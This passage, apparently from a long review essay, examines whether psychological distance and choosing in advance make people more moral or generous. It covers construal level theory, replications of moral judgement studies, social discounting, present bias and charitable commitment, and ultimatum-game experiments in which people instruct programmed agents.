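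The downstream claim is in an odder position. People may really choose differently for next year, but for other reasons, such as overlooked commitments or weaker feelings. Calderon and colleagues ask how direct effects this small could produce the large differences in judgement and behaviour that other researchers have reported. If abstraction is the link, the answer is that they can't. Suppose that distance raises abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, and that each additional standard deviation of abstraction changes people's choices by half a standard deviation, which would be a strong influence. Distance then changes choices through abstraction by

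0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04

standard deviations. In de Melo and colleagues' first experiment, people who programmed an agent offered about 0.3 standard deviations more than those who played directly. They were also programming it for a game that was about to start, which is a good deal closer than next year. Unless the questionnaire misses most of what changes when people give instructions, more abstract thinking is unlikely to account for much of that gap.

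## Moral judgement and generosity across distance

When Ruth divides $20 with a stranger, she weighs fairness against her own gain. Distance might change how she weighs them even if it barely makes her thinking more abstract. Researchers have made two seemingly contradictory predictions about this.

One hypothesis is that distance makes moral principles count for more and selfish motives for less. If so, people would condemn distant wrongs more harshly than near ones, and plan to behave better next year than they do today. Another is that people care less about anyone who is far from them. If so, they would give less to strangers than to friends, and even less when they are anonymous.

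### The act and the victim

Both predictions can be true of the same person. Suppose Ruth has promised $200 towards someone's dental treatment and would now rather spend it on a holiday. The money is due either today or next year, and goes to either her neighbour or a stranger abroad.

The holiday is worth 5 points to her. Under the first prediction, keeping her promise is worth 3 points if the payment is due today and 5 if it is due next year. Under the second, ending the toothache is worth 4 points if it is her neighbour's and 1 if it is a stranger's. She pays if keeping the promise and ending the toothache are together worth more than the holiday.

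| | For her neighbour | For a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Due today | 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 | 3 + 1 − 5 = −1 |
| Due next year | 5 + 4 − 5 = 4 | 5 + 1 − 5 = 1 |

Ruth breaks her promise only when she owes the stranger money today. She is more principled about acts that are further away and less generous to people who are further away.

The predictions conflict only if every kind of distance has the same effect, as construal level theory claims. If so, Ruth's principles should also influence her more when she deals with a stranger, which would partly offset her lack of concern. An experiment that compares friends with strangers therefore measures both effects at once, while one that changes only a date reveals little about how much people care about a victim.

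### Distant wrongs and good deeds

According to *Morality and psychological distance*, construal level theory predicts that people are more likely to use values and moral rules when they judge or plan something distant, because values and rules tend to be abstract and general. Excuses are usually specific to a situation, so they should count for less at a distance.

Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, tested this in four studies. They used short stories in which someone breaks a moral rule in circumstances that make the offence seem less serious. In one, a woman cuts up a worn-out national flag and cleans her house with the rags. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it.

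The first study was about how people describe such acts. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* reports that participants who imagined the flag story in the distant future preferred to describe the act as "desecrating a national symbol" rather than "cutting a flag into rags". Eyal and colleagues took this to mean that distance brings the principle to mind. But "desecrating" is a much harsher word, so people might choose it because they disapprove more, even if they aren't thinking more abstractly. In the Behavior Identification Form, by contrast, the abstract descriptions are the nicer ones.

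The other three studies measured moral judgement. In the second, 58 participants imagined three wrongs happening either tomorrow or next year, and condemned them more harshly when they were set next year. In the third, 40 participants judged six wrongs from either their own point of view or that of somebody they knew, and were harsher when taking the other person's. The fourth study, with 47 participants, used good deeds with a less admirable side, such as a fashion company that gives to the poor and sells more as a result. *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* reports that participants rated these deeds more positively when they were further in the future.

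Agerström and Björklund found similar effects in Sweden. In *Temporal Distance and Moral Concerns* (2009), people judged others' questionable behaviour more harshly when it was set in the distant future, and they reported stronger intentions to behave well themselves. *Moral Concerns Are Greater for Temporally Distant Events* (2009) examined situations in which selfish and altruistic motives clash, so it is more relevant to Ruth's $20 than the stories about flags and dogs are. Moral concerns were again greater for distant events, though the effect depended on how strongly people held the relevant values. However, people can intend to be generous next year without giving anything up now.

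### Opposite results from Illinois and Belgrade

Han Gong and Douglas Medin, at Northwestern University, set out to extend Eyal and colleagues' findings by changing how abstractly people were thinking instead of varying distance. In their first experiment, 34 students wrote about improving their health. Half explained why they would do it, then why that reason mattered, and so on. The other half explained how they would do it, in more and more detail. Answering "why" questions is supposed to make people think more abstractly, and answering "how" questions more concretely.

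All the students then judged four wrongs, including the flag and dog stories. The "why" group was more lenient, averaging 2.55 on a scale where 5 was the harshest judgement, compared with 3.67 for the "how" group. It should have been harsher if abstract thinking makes people rely on principles. Further experiments gave the same pattern, and the "how" groups were also more impressed by good deeds. Gong and Medin then repeated Eyal and colleagues' comparison of tomorrow with next year, using 36 American students, who judged wrongs more harshly when they were set tomorrow.

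The two teams worked together to find the reason but could not agree on one. Žeželj and Jokić therefore repeated four of the experiments in Belgrade with the original materials and a preregistered plan, in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014). They chose sample sizes that gave a 95 percent chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. In the table, a positive *g* means the result went in the direction Eyal and colleagues would predict. The intervals are approximations based on the sample sizes, because three of the four published intervals are too narrow for samples this small.

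| What the experimenters varied | What participants judged | Original sample | Belgrade sample | Belgrade *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow or next year | Three wrongs | 58 | 116 | −0.06 (−0.42 to 0.30) |
| One's own view or an acquaintance's | Six wrongs | 40 | 105 | 0.62 (0.22 to 1.01) |
| Tomorrow or next year | Three good deeds | 47 | 84 | −0.26 (−0.69 to 0.17) |
| "How" or "why" questions | Four wrongs | 34 | 48 | −0.68 (−1.26 to −0.10) |

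The results for time are fairly strong evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out a small one. Žeželj and Jokić pooled judgements of wrongs from 210 people in Israel, Illinois and Belgrade and found an effect of −0.07. This average combines conflicting results, since the Israeli participants were harsher about wrongs set next year, the Americans were harsher about wrongs set tomorrow, and the Serbs were about equally harsh about both.

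Culture may explain some of this. The Belgrade students saw little wrong with cutting up the flag, rating it +0.59 on average on a scale from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable), while Israelis rated it −2.48. Distance can hardly strengthen a principle that people don't apply in the first place. But this does not explain why the Belgrade students were no harsher at a distance about the other two stories, which they strongly condemned. They were more lenient about eating the dog next year (−3.44) than tomorrow (−4.19), though the difference narrowly missed significance.

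Only the comparison of viewpoints supported Eyal and colleagues, and its result has another possible explanation. Participants in the distant condition thought of a particular person they knew and judged the acts from that person's viewpoint. If they believed most people are more easily shocked than they are, they would give harsher answers even if their own views hadn't changed. They may have been predicting someone else's judgement, and people often predict one thing for a friend and choose another. The victims were also the same in both conditions, so the experiment did not test concern for strangers.

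### Why "why" might make people lenient

By 2014, three laboratories had found harsher judgements after "how" questions than after "why" questions, although the Israeli result did not reach statistical significance. Pooling the data from 163 people who had answered questions about their health gives a *g* of −0.34. Gong and Medin, in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, call the effect fairly robust. One explanation is that concrete thinking makes people picture the act vividly and so find it more disgusting. Another is that they notice excuses for the act but find them poor.

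In their reply, Eyal, Liberman and Trope suggest that asking why somebody broke a rule makes people look for an explanation, which reminds them of excuses. They tested this by asking 83 students to consider either why or how the characters acted as they did. Those who considered why were slightly more lenient (*p* = .079). They also reported thinking more about the circumstances (*p* = .011) and less about the moral value at stake, though this last result is uncertain because its published test statistic does not match its *p* value.

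This is a sensible idea, since "why" can ask for a cause as well as a purpose. But people in the earlier experiments answered questions about their own health, and it is much less clear why this would make them look for excuses for someone who eats a dog. Žeželj and Jokić's rejoinder reports a study of good deeds with 107 participants. The "why" group rated the deeds a little lower (4.47 against 4.87 out of 7, *p* = .089), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought about values or circumstances. Žeželj and Jokić suggest that a stricter test would start with questions about something unrelated, then check what people had in mind when they read the stories.

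The explanation also makes the theory harder to test. If "why" questions can make people think about details, researchers need to say in advance when this will happen. Otherwise they can count either result as support for the theory.

Distance may also change what people pay attention to without making them harsher overall. In *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, people judged Alex, who acted either with or without a larger goal in mind. The goal raised ratings of Alex's responsibility more among people at a distance (from 3.87 to 5.70) than among those nearby (from 4.19 to 5.02), but the two groups did not differ in overall harshness. *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent* reports similar results for a killing that happened either 75 years or two weeks ago, and for one in either Canada or Russia.

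People may also apply their principles to others more readily than to themselves. Gong and Medin cite experiments by Joris Lammers in which distance in time led people to judge others' conduct more harshly but their own more leniently. If that is right, Ruth might disapprove of a stingy offer that someone else will make next year and still plan to make one herself.

### When somebody gets hurt

Most of Eyal and colleagues' stories have no obvious victim. When there is a victim, distance often makes people more lenient. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, argue that condemning people takes time and can make enemies, while the benefits, such as a good reputation, come mostly from the people around us. They therefore expect wrongs from long ago or far away to trouble us less.

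In one study, researchers presented seven stories to 237 adults in California, a Ukrainian village and five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia. Each story had a clear victim, such as a stranger whose money a man steals or a wife whose husband beats her. Participants rated how bad each act was, then rated it again supposing first that a local leader had called it "not bad", then that it had happened long ago, and finally that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away.

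In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in 69 people in Los Angeles and 52 in Seoul. Their scale ran from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good).

| | Original story | Long ago | Far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1.98 | 2.31 | 2.23 |
| Seoul | 2.01 | 2.64 | 2.61 |

These changes are modest, and participants still thought the distant acts were clearly wrong. Piazza and Sousa similarly objected that most participants in the seven-society study had not changed their ratings at all. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that their theory predicts less condemnation, not indifference. On average, participants who became more lenient outnumbered those who became harsher by more than nine to one when the act happened long ago, and by more than eleven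 to one when it happened far away.

Those ratios are less impressive than they sound. The scale had only two grades of condemnation, "bad" and "extremely bad", and anyone who started at "extremely bad" could only become more lenient, so careless answers would have produced some of the imbalance. A nine-point scale helps a little, but people in Los Angeles and Seoul also started near the end of it.

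The wording is also a problem, because a distant society, or one long ago, may have had different rules, and people might excuse someone for following them. "Next year" does not suggest different rules, so the stories about the past and those about the future may differ in more than distance. The questions also varied the distance of the act and its victim together, so they cannot show which of the two mattered. Gong and Medin's American students judged acts set tomorrow more harshly than acts set next year, even though the stories had no obvious victims. This counts against the idea that distance makes people harsher about broken rules and more lenient about harm.

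### Giving to people who are far away

Research on generosity supports the second prediction more directly, because participants have to decide what to give. De Melo and colleagues cite studies in which people offered more to those closer to them in their social networks, such as friends.

Economists and psychologists call this decline in generosity social discounting. In a typical experiment, people imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with the very closest at number 1 and somebody they barely know at number 100. They then say how much money they would give up so that the person at a certain place on the list receives a larger sum. Researchers often describe the answers with the formula

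*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*),

where *V* is the sum the other person would receive, *N* is that person's place on the list, *k* measures how quickly generosity fades and *v* is the most that the participant would give up. Suppose *V* is $80 and Ruth's *k* is 0.05. She would give up about $76 for the person at number 1, $40 for the person at number 20 and $13 for the person at number 100. Her generosity therefore falls fastest among the people she knows well.

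Besides affection, Ruth may have another reason to give more to the people at the top of the list. They often share her home or can return a favour, so some of the money may come back to her. The curve shows how much less people give to those further away, but it doesn't separate concern for others from these benefits to the giver.

De Melo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith in which people offered much less when neither the recipients nor the experimenters could identify them. The researchers saw anonymity as a form of social distance. But hiding Ruth's name from the experimenter protects her reputation if she keeps the money, without moving the recipient any further away from her. So some of the generosity that disappears under anonymity was probably concern for reputation. This matters for Ruth's program too, since she might care less about her reputation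 if the stranger blames the machine.

Being close to a victim also seems to affect what people do more than what they think is right. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 participants considered 24 dilemmas. Some said whether an action was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. Closeness to the potential victim influenced the second group's answers more. So a person can hold the same principle for friends and strangers and still help her friends more. An instruction to a machine decides what will happen, so it might depend on closeness as other choices of action do.

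### Whether principles are more abstract than self-interest

The first prediction assumes that moral principles are more abstract than selfish motives. Mårtensson explains in *Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments* that researchers count values as high-level because people represent them as abstract and central to their identity. But many people would say the same of their ambitions. Both moral and selfish motives can be abstract or concrete.

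| | Abstract | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Treat people equally | Comfort the child who is crying in front of you |
| Selfish | Get ahead in life | Take the $20 on the table |

If distance favours abstract motives, it should strengthen both "treat people equally" and "get ahead in life", and weaken both the urge to comfort a crying child and the temptation of $20. The theory doesn't predict which of the two abstract motives will be stronger. Distance will seem good for morality in an experiment that compares an abstract principle with a concrete temptation, but could seem bad for it in one that compares ambition with the urge to comfort the child.

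Trope and Liberman's rule that a low-level feature matters only if the high-level one is present also leaves open whether fairness is high-level or low-level. Somebody selling a car cares whether the price is fair only if there is a sale to be made. Her purpose is to make money, and fairness limits how she pursues it. For a parent dividing a gift between two children, fairness may be the whole purpose. Construal level theory therefore predicts that distance will make the parent fairer and the seller tougher, if each sees the situation this way.

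Distance may favour some moral concerns over others. *The Influence of Temporal and Spatial Distance on Moral Judgment*, a Swedish study, found that distance in time led students to give more weight to justice and less to care. This fits the idea that justice is mostly a matter of general rules and care is a response to particular people. But only women judged wrongs in the distant future more harshly, and distance in space had no effect. The result for time needs a large replication before it can count as strong evidence.

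### Stronger values instead of better ones

To reconcile the two predictions in bargaining, Giacomantonio and colleagues proposed in 2010 that distance strengthens whichever values a person already holds. Someone who cares about fairness would become fairer at a distance, and someone who mainly wants to do well for herself would become more selfish.

This predicts no general gain in fairness. Suppose two kinds of people each have $10 to divide. At close range, fair-minded people offer $4.50 and self-interested people offer $3. Distance raises the first offer to $5 and lowers the second to $2. If a share *p* of the group is fair-minded, the average offer changes by

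0.50*p* − 1.00(1 − *p*).

The average rises only if more than two thirds of the group is fair-minded. If the group is evenly split, the average falls from $3.75 to $3.50. Two laboratories could therefore get opposite results from the same experiment because they recruited different people.

Agerström and Björklund's finding that the effect of time depends on how strongly people hold their values fits this view, though it does not show that selfish people become more selfish. The Belgrade results fit it less well. Those students strongly condemned two of the three wrongs, so they should have judged those two more harshly when they imagined them happening next year, but they did not.

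To test the idea properly, researchers have to measure people's values before the experiment. They should also measure how widely the offers vary, because distance widens the gap between the two groups in the example from $1.50 to $3, whatever happens to the average. Stronger values could explain why people who programmed agents for de Melo and colleagues made higher offers, if most of them were already inclined to be fair. But if that is the reason, the selfish minority would also have told their agents to offer less than they would have offered directly.

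## Choices made ahead of time

Ruth might also offer the stranger more next month than today for reasons other than thinking about the money more abstractly or holding her values more strongly. She may want to be fair on both occasions but find it harder when the money is in front of her. She may be unable to go back on what she said earlier. Or she may enjoy making a promise that hasn't cost her anything yet.

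### Present bias

Economists have a simple model of temptation. Present bias is extra weight on rewards available immediately, compared with all later ones. In the model, a person multiplies every delayed reward by the same number, β, which is less than 1:

value = reward now + β × (all later rewards).

Suppose Ruth shares a workshop with a colleague and it needs cleaning. She can go home and enjoy a free afternoon, worth 10 points to her, or stay and help, and he will return the favour next week, which is worth 12. Her β is 0.7. On the day, the free afternoon counts as 10 and the favour as 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so she goes home. If he had asked her a week earlier, both rewards would have been in the future. The afternoon would have counted as 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the favour as 8.4, so she would have agreed to help.

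Ordinary impatience doesn't lead to this change of mind. If Ruth took 30 percent off a reward for each week she had to wait, she would compare 10 with 8.4 on the day, and 7 with 5.9 a week earlier, so she would plan to go home and then do so. Present bias reverses her choice because β reduces the value of all later rewards by the same proportion, whether they come next week or the week after, but doesn't reduce the value of immediate ones.

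A β of 0.7 is a strong bias. Kölle and Wenner (2021), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, estimated a value of about 0.91 for people scheduling their own work, and they cite a meta-analysis with similar results. At 0.91 the favour counts as 10.9, and Ruth stays to help. She would change her mind only if the favour was worth between 10 and 11 points, compared with between 10 and 14.3 at a β of 0.7. So the bias that experimenters usually find in tasks like these changes the decision only when the choice is already close.

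### When everyone gets the money at once

The model doesn't apply directly to many laboratory games. When Ruth divides $20, she and the stranger receive their shares at the same time. In a prisoner's dilemma where the experimenter pays everyone at the end, the $3 for defecting likewise arrives at the same time as the $2 for cooperating. Delay then shrinks both rewards equally, so their order doesn't change. Choosing in advance can reduce temptation in these games only if people feel the temptation at the moment of choice. For example, a responder might get immediate satisfaction from refusing an insulting offer, and a driver might notice a short-term gain that hardly occurs to someone programming a vehicle beforehand.

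Kölle and Wenner formally describe the one exception. Ruth might be impatient about her own money but not about the stranger's. Suppose she can keep $10 or let the stranger have $12, and she values each of the stranger's dollars three quarters as much as one of her own.

| | Her $10 | The stranger's $12 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money arrives today | 10 | 9 | Keep |
| Money arrives next month, β = 0.7 for both | 7 | 6.3 | Keep |
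| Money arrives next month, β = 0.7 for her money only | 7 | 9 | Give |

Kölle and Wenner tested this with 240 participants, who came to a laboratory in Cologne once a week for three weeks. The participants did tedious work, using a code table to turn eight-letter words into numbers. In the first week, they decided how to divide tasks between the second and third weeks, both for themselves and for somebody else. They also divided tasks between themselves and another person, as in a dictator game. In the second week, they made all these decisions again, and the experimenters then picked one decision at random to carry out.

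Participants put off their own work when it became immediate. They had planned to do an average of 23.85 tasks in the second week, but when that week came they chose 22.73. When they chose for other people, the average fell only from 23.35 to 23.05, which was not a significant change. If people are more impatient for themselves than for others, they should also become less generous when the work is about to start.

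When both people had to work in the second week, participants took on 16.16 tasks themselves if they decided in advance and 15.08 if they decided on the day. Immediacy doesn't seem to have been the reason for this drop, because participants also became slightly less generous when all the work was in the third week, going from 15.62 tasks at the first decision to 14.98 at the second. The two declines differed by less than half a task (*p* = .247).

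In a 2018 version of their paper, Kölle and Wenner reported "a substantial present bias in generosity". Their first experiment pointed that way, with an extra decline of 1.80 tasks when the work was immediate. They then ran a larger, preregistered replication, in which the difference was 0.59 tasks in the opposite direction. In the published article (2023), they report no evidence that generosity is inconsistent over time. This is a good reason for caution about other single experiments on the subject.

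Kölle and Wenner suggest that people with opposite tendencies may cancel each other out. They estimate that 56 percent of participants were more impatient about their own work than about the other person's, and 42 percent were less impatient. They may be right, but they estimated each person's impatience from only 48 choices, and random error would also put roughly half the participants on each side.

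### Wanting and feeling that one should

Some psychologists describe temptation as a conflict between two selves. The "want" self prefers the option that is more enjoyable right now, and the "should" self prefers the one that is better in the long run. In the workshop, going home is the want option and helping is the should option.

In four experiments on donations, public policy and self-improvement, Rogers and Bazerman (*Future lock-in*, 2008) found that people more often choose what they think they should do when the choice will take effect in the distant future. One experiment, whose description is quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Beware Commitment*, used policies that people felt they should support but did not want to, including one on the price of gas. Half the participants read that the policies would start as soon as possible, and half read that they would start much later,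 for instance in two years. The second group supported the policies more.

Present bias can explain this. Drivers start paying more for gas as soon as the policy begins, while the environmental benefits take longer. Delaying the policy by two years puts the costs in the future too. But other possible explanations don't involve temptation. A driver with two years' notice has time to buy a smaller car, and she may doubt that the policy will ever take effect.

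Rogers and Bazerman also ran a test that avoids this problem by changing only what people were thinking about. According to the Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *To think more ethically stay focused on the future*, participants read about a policy that was good for the environment but costly for consumers, in a description that focused them on either the present or the future. Those who focused on the future were more willing to accept the costs. But the future-focused description may also make people think harder about the environment, which isn't the same as making gas prices bother them less.

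Temptation seems the more likely explanation for these results, because distance in time barely changes how abstractly people describe activities. The results don't rule out abstraction, though, since what a person "should" do is often a matter of principle.

### Agreeing now and paying later

Charities can apply this finding by asking people to give more later. Breman (2011), in *Give more tomorrow*, tested this in two field experiments with people who already donated monthly. She asked some to increase their donations immediately, some starting in one month, and others starting in two months. Donors agreed to larger increases when they started later. In Breman's 2006 working paper, the average increase was 32 percent higher for donors who could start later, and 96.6 percent of donors had kept their increase after a year.

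Breman's design doesn't quite match the present-bias model. *Time inconsistent charitable giving* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2021) points out that even the "immediate" increases began about two weeks after the request. Both groups were therefore choosing for the future, and a strict version of the model predicts no difference between them. Donors may think of this month's bank statement as the present, but the present in the model is usually shorter than that. The low dropout rate is also hard to interpret, since monthly donations continue unless the donor cancels them.

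Andreoni and Serra-Garcia compared giving today with giving in a week. Their 352 participants visited a laboratory twice, seven days apart, and received a fee each time. On the first visit, everyone decided whether to give $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity. In the group that would pay from that day's fee, 31 percent agreed, compared with 45 percent in the group that would pay from the following week's fee. Nobody could reconsider on the second visit.

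Here, too, the delay applied to both the donor's cost and the charity's gain, so present bias explains the result only if people are more impatient about their own money. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia instead propose that people enjoy looking generous and can start enjoying it as soon as they say yes.

Suppose giving $5 costs Ruth 5 points and gives her a satisfaction worth 4, both of which she feels when she pays. Agreeing also makes her look generous to the person asking, which is worth 0.8. If she has to pay at once, the total is

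4 + 0.8 − 5 = −0.2,

and she refuses. If she pays next week, she looks generous today and again when she hands over the money, though perhaps only half as much the second time. The total is then

4 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 5 = 0.2,

and she agrees. She doesn't need any present bias for this. If she does have some, she might agree even if nobody admired her the second time. With a β of 0.7, the admiration today counts in full and everything next week counts for less, so the total is 0.8 + 0.7 × (4 − 5) = 0.1.

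This could help explain why Kölle and Wenner found so little. Participants in their experiment could hardly judge others' selfishness from how long they worked, so there was little admiration to gain. Participants also divided work with another person instead of giving money to a charity, which may matter just as much.

Other experiments found the opposite of Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's result. Both pairs of researchers cite work by Kovarik and by Dreber and colleagues, in which dictators kept more money for themselves when everybody had to wait for it. Perhaps this is because giving can be tempting too. Someone who meets a person in need may give on impulse and regret it later, and a choice made in advance would then be less generous. So whether deciding early makes people kinder depends on whether their impulse at the time would be to give or to keep.

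### Treating a future self like someone else

People may also promise more for later because it seems that somebody else will have to do it. In a 2008 experiment by Pronin, Olivola and Kennedy, students agreed to drink a mixture of ketchup and soy sauce, believing that drinking more would help science more. According to the magazine Nautilus, those who had to drink it that day agreed to two tablespoons, while those who would drink it the following semester agreed to an average of half a cup, four times as much. Those deciding for other students also chose an average of half a cup.

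If Ruth treats her future self this way, dividing next month's $20 is a little like dividing a friend's. A generous split costs her nothing today, and the Ruth who will pay for it feels like someone else, so she could be generous to the stranger without being any less selfish.

But the students may have treated their future selves and other people alike for different reasons, without seeing their future selves as other people. Disgust is strongest when the drink is on the table, and a drink for next semester or for another student was not. Present bias would explain the choices for next semester, and the empathy gap would explain the choices for other students. There is also limited support elsewhere for the idea that people see their future selves as others. FORRT's *Temporal differences in trait self-ascription*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat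 a related study by Pronin and Ross, with mixed results.

### Keeping the option to back out

If Ruth knows she will be tempted to leave her colleague with the cleaning, she might want to make her promise binding. When people want to commit themselves, economists often take it as evidence that they foresee their own weakness. In Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's second experiment, people could commit themselves, and those who later changed their minds mostly avoided doing so.

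In the experiment, 163 participants decided twice whether to give $5 in the second week, once a week ahead and once on the day. Only one of the two decisions would count. In the first week, participants also chose whether their first decision would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of counting.

| First answer | Answer on the day | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Give | Give | 25.2% |
| Give | Refuse | 22.7% |
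| Refuse | Give | 14.1% |
| Refuse | Refuse | 38.0% |

More people backed out of giving than switched to giving, though the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = .07) until the researchers added data from a repeat of the experiment. About two thirds of those who backed out had chosen the 10 percent option. They had agreed to give $5, but the charity received an expected 50 cents from each of them. Among people who agreed in the first week to give, those who chose more commitment were more likely to give on the day.

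This fits the idea that some people want the pleasure of promising but don't much want to pay. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia concede, however, that people who fail to foresee their temptation and slightly prefer to keep their options open could behave the same way. Some participants may also have misunderstood the percentages.

An irrevocable choice can matter even when it doesn't change what anybody wants. According to the table, 47.9 percent of participants would have given if the first answers had all counted, compared with 39.3 percent if the answers on the day had counted. A charity that held people to their first answer would therefore have collected about a fifth more, provided that people made the same promises knowing they couldn't back out. The preference for the 10 percent option suggests that some would not have promised to give.

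### Who hears the promise

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's third experiment varied the audience, which should matter if people promise in order to look generous. In some sessions, the 20 or so other participants would learn what each person had decided. In others, only the experimenters knew, as before. In these private sessions, promises exceeded final gifts by about 10 percentage points.

That gap grew by 20 points when the others heard about the promise and how binding it was, but not about the final decision. This is the best support for the theory, because people promised more while they had an audience but did not give more once it was gone. When the others heard about all the decisions, people again promised more. Under the theory, they should also have given more on the day, but they did not.

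When the others heard only about the promise, people promised no more than usual, and the share who gave on the day fell by about 14 percentage points. The theory had predicted the fall, since the audience wouldn't know who gave. But participants had also learned how many others had refused in the first week, and that may have discouraged them. Whatever the reason, publicising only the promises would have cost the charity money.

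### Separating the three effects

A person who decides in advance may be less tempted, may be unable to change her mind, and may enjoy having promised. To separate these effects, an experimenter must vary more than the date. Suppose Ruth and many others each decide how to split $20 with a stranger, either a week ahead or on the day, and nobody learns what they chose. If those who decide early offer more, reduced temptation is a good explanation, though they might also be trying to impress themselves. If the experimenter lets half of the early deciders revise their splits, the difference in what the strangers finally receive shows how much it matters that the choice is binding. If the experimenter announces some of the early splits straight away, any further increase is probably due to the pleasure of promising.

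In Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's first experiment, people who gave later did not have to part with the money that day, could not reconsider, and got credit for their promise at once. A person who programs an agent may be in a similar position. But if the game starts immediately and nobody knows who wrote the instructions, the programmer gains little from promising and has little distance from temptation. The main similarity left is that the choice is binding.

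A binding choice can also help in bargaining by changing what the other side does. Suppose Ruth is the responder in an ultimatum game over $10, and she has irrevocably decided to refuse anything below $4. A proposer who knows this and cares only about money will offer $4, whereas he would have offered a few cents to a responder he thought would take anything. Ruth gets more without refusing an offer, and without being any angrier or fairer than before. But the proposer has to know about her decision before he makes his offer. If she states her answers privately, as players using the strategy method usually do, they can't influence him, and if he offers less than $4, both get nothing.

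## Programmed agents in bargaining games

The responders who programmed agents for de Melo and colleagues committed themselves privately, by filling in a form. A computer script always offered them 2 or 3 tickets out of 20, so they could gain nothing by refusing. Yet they refused these offers far more often than people who played directly.

These experiments were early evidence about instructing machines. The agents had no discretion, so any difference from direct play comes from what people entered rather than from how an agent interpreted it. For the same reason, the experiments are a poor guide to looser instructions.

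### More generous offers

The first experiment was about proposers. Its 197 participants were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each received $2 plus any lottery prize. They believed they were dealing with another participant or with an agent that represented one, and they waited 30 to 45 seconds while a fictitious server "matched" them, but the same script answered everybody. It accepted any offer of 10 tickets or more, usually accepted 8 or 9, usually refused 4 to 7, and always refused anything lower.

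People offered an average of 7.22 tickets (36 percent of the total) through an agent and 6.39 (32 percent) directly, so both averages were well below half. The difference was only just significant (*p* = .043). If the true effect is as large as the one observed, another experiment of the same size would have about an even chance of detecting it. An experiment with an 80 percent chance would require roughly 370 people.

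An earlier conference paper, *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, almost certainly describes the same experiment rather than an independent confirmation. It has the same design, 194 participants and nearly the same averages (7.09 and 6.33). The average offer in the ultimatum game is 8.27 tickets in both papers.

The explanation changed between the papers. In 2016, de Melo and colleagues suggested that people care about their reputation when they create an agent, because it may represent them in many encounters. In 2018, they rejected this because the participants were anonymous and met each counterpart only once. They argued instead that programming makes people think through every situation that might arise and look for a rule that suits them all. That may be right, but the offers can't count as a test of it, because the team already had them when it preferred the reputation explanation.

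The newer explanation also fits proposers badly. They entered one number for each game whether or not they used an agent, so programming gave them no extra situations to think about. No proposers set their offers early without an agent, so the higher offers could have come from the agent or from the timing.

The 2016 paper includes a useful test of the idea that distance strengthens whatever values people already hold. Before the games, participants took a short test of how much they cared about other people's payoffs. It classed 60 percent as cooperators, who offered 8.01 tickets, while the rest offered 5.41. If using an agent strengthened people's values, it should have widened this gap. The gap did not change significantly (*p* = .117), though a sample this small could easily have missed a moderate change.

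### Refusals with and without a machine

The results for responders are stronger. In the second experiment, people accepted 39 percent of the unfair offers when responding through an agent and 62 percent when responding directly (*p* < .001). These figures average the ultimatum and impunity games, since everyone played both. With either method, people accepted more often in the impunity game (69 percent) than in the ultimatum game (32 percent).

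In the third experiment, the group that used the strategy method without an agent went through the same list of offers as the programmers, but were asked to report their decisions in advance instead of customising an agent. In 2017, *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* described a further experiment in which some responders gave their list of answers to another participant, who would act for them but receive none of the tickets.

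| Experiment | Participants | Direct play | Machine agent | Strategy method, no agent | Human representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (2018 paper) | 198 | 62% | 39% | – | – |
| Third (2018 paper) | 300 | 60% | 45% | 46% | – |
| Conference paper (2017) | 145 | 53% | 37% | – | 38% |

The third experiment is the most informative. People who listed their answers in advance without an agent accepted unfair offers 14 percentage points less often than direct players did, and adding the agent made almost no difference. Specifying responses in advance is therefore enough to produce the effect, even without a machine. A short summary of the work by de Melo and colleagues draws much the same conclusion.

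The acceptance rates of 45 and 46 percent are too imprecise to show that the two groups match closely. Given the published standard errors, the rate with the agent could be anywhere from about 12 points lower to 10 points higher. A machine might therefore still have a modest effect of its own in either direction.

The 2017 result shows that it made little difference whether a person or a program received the list, but the person had no more discretion than the program. Unlike a client who hires a lawyer, these participants had no reason to expect their representative to use judgement. The experiment also lacked a group who listed their answers without any representative, so only the third experiment shows that people don't need a go-between at all.

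Some of these results are not very secure on their own. The 2017 experiment had fewer than 50 people in each group, and its overall *p*-value was .022. But all three comparisons between agents and direct play found fewer acceptances with agents. The precision-weighted average difference is about 18 points, with an interval from roughly 11 to 25, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The greater concern is that one team ran all three comparisons on one platform with nearly the same software, and none of the articles mentions a preregistered plan. No other laboratory appears to have published a direct replication.

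If anger makes people refuse unfair offers, direct players should refuse more often, so the direction of the effect is surprising. Perhaps they are more tempted at that moment to take the tickets than to refuse.

### Why a list of answers might lead to more refusals

De Melo and colleagues think that people who have to decide many cases want to be consistent, and that social norms help them do so. Ruth will probably look for a cut-off as she goes down a list of 21 offers. "Nothing below 8" is easier to defend than "anything above zero", and an offer of 2 may look meaner on a list that also includes an offer of 10.

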